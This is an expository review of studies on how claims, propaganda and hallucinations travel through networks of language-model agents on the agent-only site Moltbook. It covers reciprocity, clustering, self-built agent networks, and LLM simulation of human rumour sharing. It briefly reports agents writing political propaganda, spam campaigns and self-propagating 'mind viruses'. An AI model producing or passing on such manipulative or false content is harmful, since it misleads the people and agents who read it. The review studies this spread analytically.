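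On Moltbook, the agents that comment most widely are rarely the ones whose posts attract the most commenters. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined 192,410 comments from the site's first 12 days. One agent had commented on posts by 3,473 others, whereas the most widely answered author had received comments from 423. The researchers scored agents both as commenters and as authors, and the two top-20 lists had no agents in common. An author who attracts many comments can put a claim in front of many agents at once, while a prolific commenter can place it in thousands of discussions where perhaps nobody reads it. Degree in an undirected network would not distinguish between these two kinds of hub.

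Upvotes were distributed even more unequally than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 compared with 0.601, where 0 means every account has the same amount and 1 means one account has everything. The first quarter of posting agents to arrive received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, while the last quarter received 1.9. This looks like a hierarchy in which early success attracts more success, though the early agents also had more days to collect votes.

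Reciprocity, the share of links that have a matching link in the other direction, differs between the studies. Price and colleagues report 1.0%, Li and colleagues 12.9% and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) 19.7%. Much of the gap between the first two probably comes from what they counted. Price and colleagues could collect only comments made directly on posts, and no more than 100 for each post, so their data omit an author's replies to commenters under its own post. Li and colleagues' larger network has about 13,500 mutual pairs of agents, and the 19,580 replies in their dataset could account for all of them. All three figures are below the 30–70% that *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* cites for some human social networks.

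### Clustering and short paths in a network of hubs

The published clustering figures differ even more. Li and colleagues report an average of 0.542. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* gives 0.470 and 0.043 for a single network because it calculates clustering in two ways. The first figure is the average over agents, as defined at the start. The second is the share of all neighbour pairs in the network that are linked, which gives far more weight to agents with many neighbours.

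Suppose a hub has 100 contacts, each of which is also linked to exactly one other contact. Every contact has two neighbours, the hub and its partner, and these are linked to each other, so the contact's clustering is 1. The average over all 101 agents is 0.99. But only 50 of the hub's 4,950 pairs of neighbours are linked, so clustering calculated over all pairs of neighbours in the network is 0.03.

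A contagion that needs two sources could not spread far in this network without converting the hub, even though average clustering is almost at its maximum. High average clustering on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of the overlapping neighbourhoods that helped behaviour spread in Centola's experiment. Hubs may not fully explain the clustering, though, because *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found more of it than unequal degrees alone would produce.

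*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a much lower average of 0.109, along with a mean path length of 3.44 and a diameter of 9. The network's density of 0.011 and average degree of about four imply that it has only a few hundred agents, so it covers a small part of the site. According to the paper, the short paths mean that information can travel efficiently between any two agents.

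That conclusion leaves out the order of events. Suppose an agent comments on C's post on Monday and on A's post on Tuesday. The network contains a two-link path from A to C, but a claim in A's post can't have reached C by that route, because the agent wrote to C before it read A's post. Such cases must be common on Moltbook. In Price and colleagues' data, 46% of accounts acted only once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. Path length in a network that combines all the days of activity is at best a lower limit on the number of steps a claim would need.

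One-way contact persisted as the site grew. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, collected 17.7 million comments up to the end of July 2026 and compared Moltbook with Reddit over a similar period in 2008, just after Reddit began to let users create communities. They counted every pattern of links among three users. Cases in which one user comments on two others and neither responds were much more common on Moltbook. Patterns with mutual exchange, chains, and cases in which two users comment on the same author were more common on Reddit.

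Only a quarter of Moltbook's active agents ever commented, compared with 41% of Reddit's users, but those that did averaged 390 comments each, compared with 62 on Reddit. The spread of a false claim on Moltbook would probably depend heavily on what this minority reads and repeats. Moltbook's communities also differed less from one another in content than Reddit's, so a label such as "a network of topic communities" applies equally to both sites but describes them poorly.

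### The search for a false claim

No study appears to have tracked a claim known to be false from one Moltbook agent to another. Several have looked for harmful or persuasive content and mostly found a few agents repeating themselves.

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify 673,127 posts and labelled about 1% as political propaganda, which may be true or false. Only 1,402 of 93,714 agents had written any, and 50 of these wrote 49% of it. Production was therefore about as concentrated as the sharing of fake news on Twitter. These figures don't show that the propaganda spread. Of the comments on propaganda posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda, compared with 4.7% of comments on political posts without propaganda. The propaganda itself may therefore have added about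 two percentage points. The researchers did not examine whether commenters later wrote propaganda of their own.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, searched Moltbook for ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. In each case they found, one or a few agents had written most of the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorted malicious activity into 74 classes and profiled two spam campaigns. Both papers identify the senders but not any agents they persuaded.

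Emotions don't seem to spread easily either. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts on Moltbook attracted many more replies than other posts, but that the replies were usually neutral. Counting replies would therefore have given a false impression of contagion. Similarly, a false post might attract many comments from agents that correct it.

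*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) comes closest to the right method. It traces phrases of two to five words across posts and tests whether an agent becomes more likely to use a phrase as its exposure grows. If that likelihood rose ever more steeply with exposure, it would suggest complex contagion. However, the paper counts any such phrase that two agents have used as a cascade. Agents that run the same model will often arrive at the same phrase independently, and an agent that quotes a false claim to reject it would count as having adopted it.

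*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that public records can't show how far an agent on Moltbook acts on its own decisions and how far on its user's instructions. Experiments avoid this problem, but even a better method would not remove it from the public records. If one person told 50 agents to post the same falsehood an hour apart, the record would look like a cascade. Moltbook also publishes vote totals without the voters' identities, which removes one of the few signs that an agent had seen a post. For now, evidence on fabricated claims comes from simulations such as the one by Yu and colleagues, who also tested whether false beliefs persisted after the agents promoting them had withdrawn.

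### Networks that agents build themselves

Experiments can combine some of an open platform's freedom with knowledge of what is true. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy let agents form links and then tested what spread along them. Each population had two types of agent, which differed in their language model, their role or both. The network grew from four unconnected agents over 100 steps:

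1. A program chooses pairs of agents that might communicate, often including a new arrival.
2. One agent in each pair writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it.
3. The other agent decides how much text, how many rounds and how much reasoning effort to grant.
4. The program adds these amounts to the weight of the link, after rescaling them so that every step adds the same total.

When the types differed only in the strength of their models, the stronger type generally gained more influence, which the researchers measured as outgoing communication divided by incoming communication. But agents with the role of "explainer" became more influential than "verifiers", even when the verifiers ran a stronger model.

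The agents had less freedom than this summary suggests. In step 1, the program favours whichever type already has more communication, so part of the advantage of prominence is built in. In step 3, the agent also sees the other agent's model and role in its prompt and has to judge how reliable that agent is. It could therefore favour Gemini-3.5-Flash over Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite just because of its name.

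In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) also found that language models preferred popular contacts. They showed new agents 10 or 50 randomly selected members of a network and asked them to choose a few. Agents running four models consistently favoured members with more connections. When the prompt also listed political orientation or religious practice, the networks split into groups of similar members. The agents did not spread claims through these networks, but the results suggest that agents choosing their own contacts would produce both hubs and clusters.

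To test what spreads, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze their finished networks and ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions. In each round, every agent received messages from all the agents with links to it, and they recorded the shares of agents that answered correctly and that hallucinated. Over the five rounds, correct answers became more common and hallucinations less common if the more prominent type of agent was also the more reliable, and the opposite happened if it was the less reliable.

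Prominence can reverse the outcome. Suppose, for example, that one type of agent is right 90% of the time and the other 30%, that their errors are independent, and that each agent adopts the majority view among five messages.

| Share of messages from the reliable type | Messages that are right | Agents that are right after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 68% |
| 20% | 42% | 35% |

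Majority voting magnifies whichever answer starts ahead, and the more prominent type of agent determines which answer that is. The first and last rows could describe the same graph with the two types swapped. Density, clustering, spectral radius and degree distribution would then be identical, so none of them could predict whether truth or hallucination would win, and centrality could help only if we also knew which agents were reliable.

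The experiment's results point in the same direction as this account, but the paper shows the rates only in a chart, and the caption and main text disagree about what the chart's two halves compare. According to the caption, they compare networks where the prominent type of agent is reliable with networks where it is unreliable. According to the text, one half shows hallucinations that start with central or peripheral agents, and the other shows true evidence. The claim that hallucinations from peripheral agents often spread no further therefore has less support than it first seemed. Since all the agents ran the same model, the difference in reliability must have come from something other than the model, most likely the agents' roles.

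In a further test, the researchers changed the flow of information directly by reducing the weight of links from the prominent type to the other type. Answers improved somewhat when the prominent type was less reliable and got worse when it was more reliable. Reducing the influence of hubs is therefore a sensible defence only when there is reason to distrust them.

### Can agents stand in for people?

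Researchers often use language-model agents to simulate how rumours spread among people. This works only if the agents respond to their social surroundings roughly as people do. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested this with three surveys about false claims: 486 Americans on public health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. Respondents rated how accurate the claims were and how willing they were to share them. The surveys also asked about their attitudes, habits and background, and about the people they discussed things with.

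The researchers gave language models a written profile of each person and asked them to answer as that person would. The simulated answers correlated moderately with the real ones, but the relationships behind them were wrong.

| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
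| Variance in belief that profiles explain, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variance in belief that profiles explain, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

People often share things they don't believe and keep beliefs to themselves. The simulated respondents did both much less often. A simulation built on them would therefore treat the spread of a post as the spread of a belief, though these are separate outcomes in the studies of Twitter.

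Choi and colleagues' result on personal networks is the most relevant to graph measures. They removed one group of features at a time from a statistical model and measured how much worse it predicted respondents' answers. Removing personal-network features made little or no difference for simulated respondents, but it clearly reduced accuracy for people, as did removing attitudes and behaviour. Moving the network information elsewhere in the simulated respondents' profiles did not correct this. When the language models explained their answers, they mentioned trust in science and political leaning far more often than personal contacts.

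Part of the contrast may arise because the researchers averaged all the models' answers for each profile, while each person answered only once. If a profile explained 30% of the variance in each model's answers and the rest were independent noise, averaging ten such models would raise this to 81% without making any of them more predictable. Averaging could also hide differences in how the models used network information. But averaging alone may not explain why the network features were almost irrelevant.

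The models also read only a description of a person's contacts and received no messages from them. In Baumann and Starnini's task, by contrast, agents responded strongly to the number of contacts who had shared a post. An agent can respond strongly to what its neighbours are doing now and still neglect how a person's friendships have shaped that person's beliefs. Current messages might therefore have too much influence on a simulated rumour, and the history of each relationship too little. A graph measure that predicts spread well in such a simulation would still need testing on data from people before anyone used it to forecast a human rumour.
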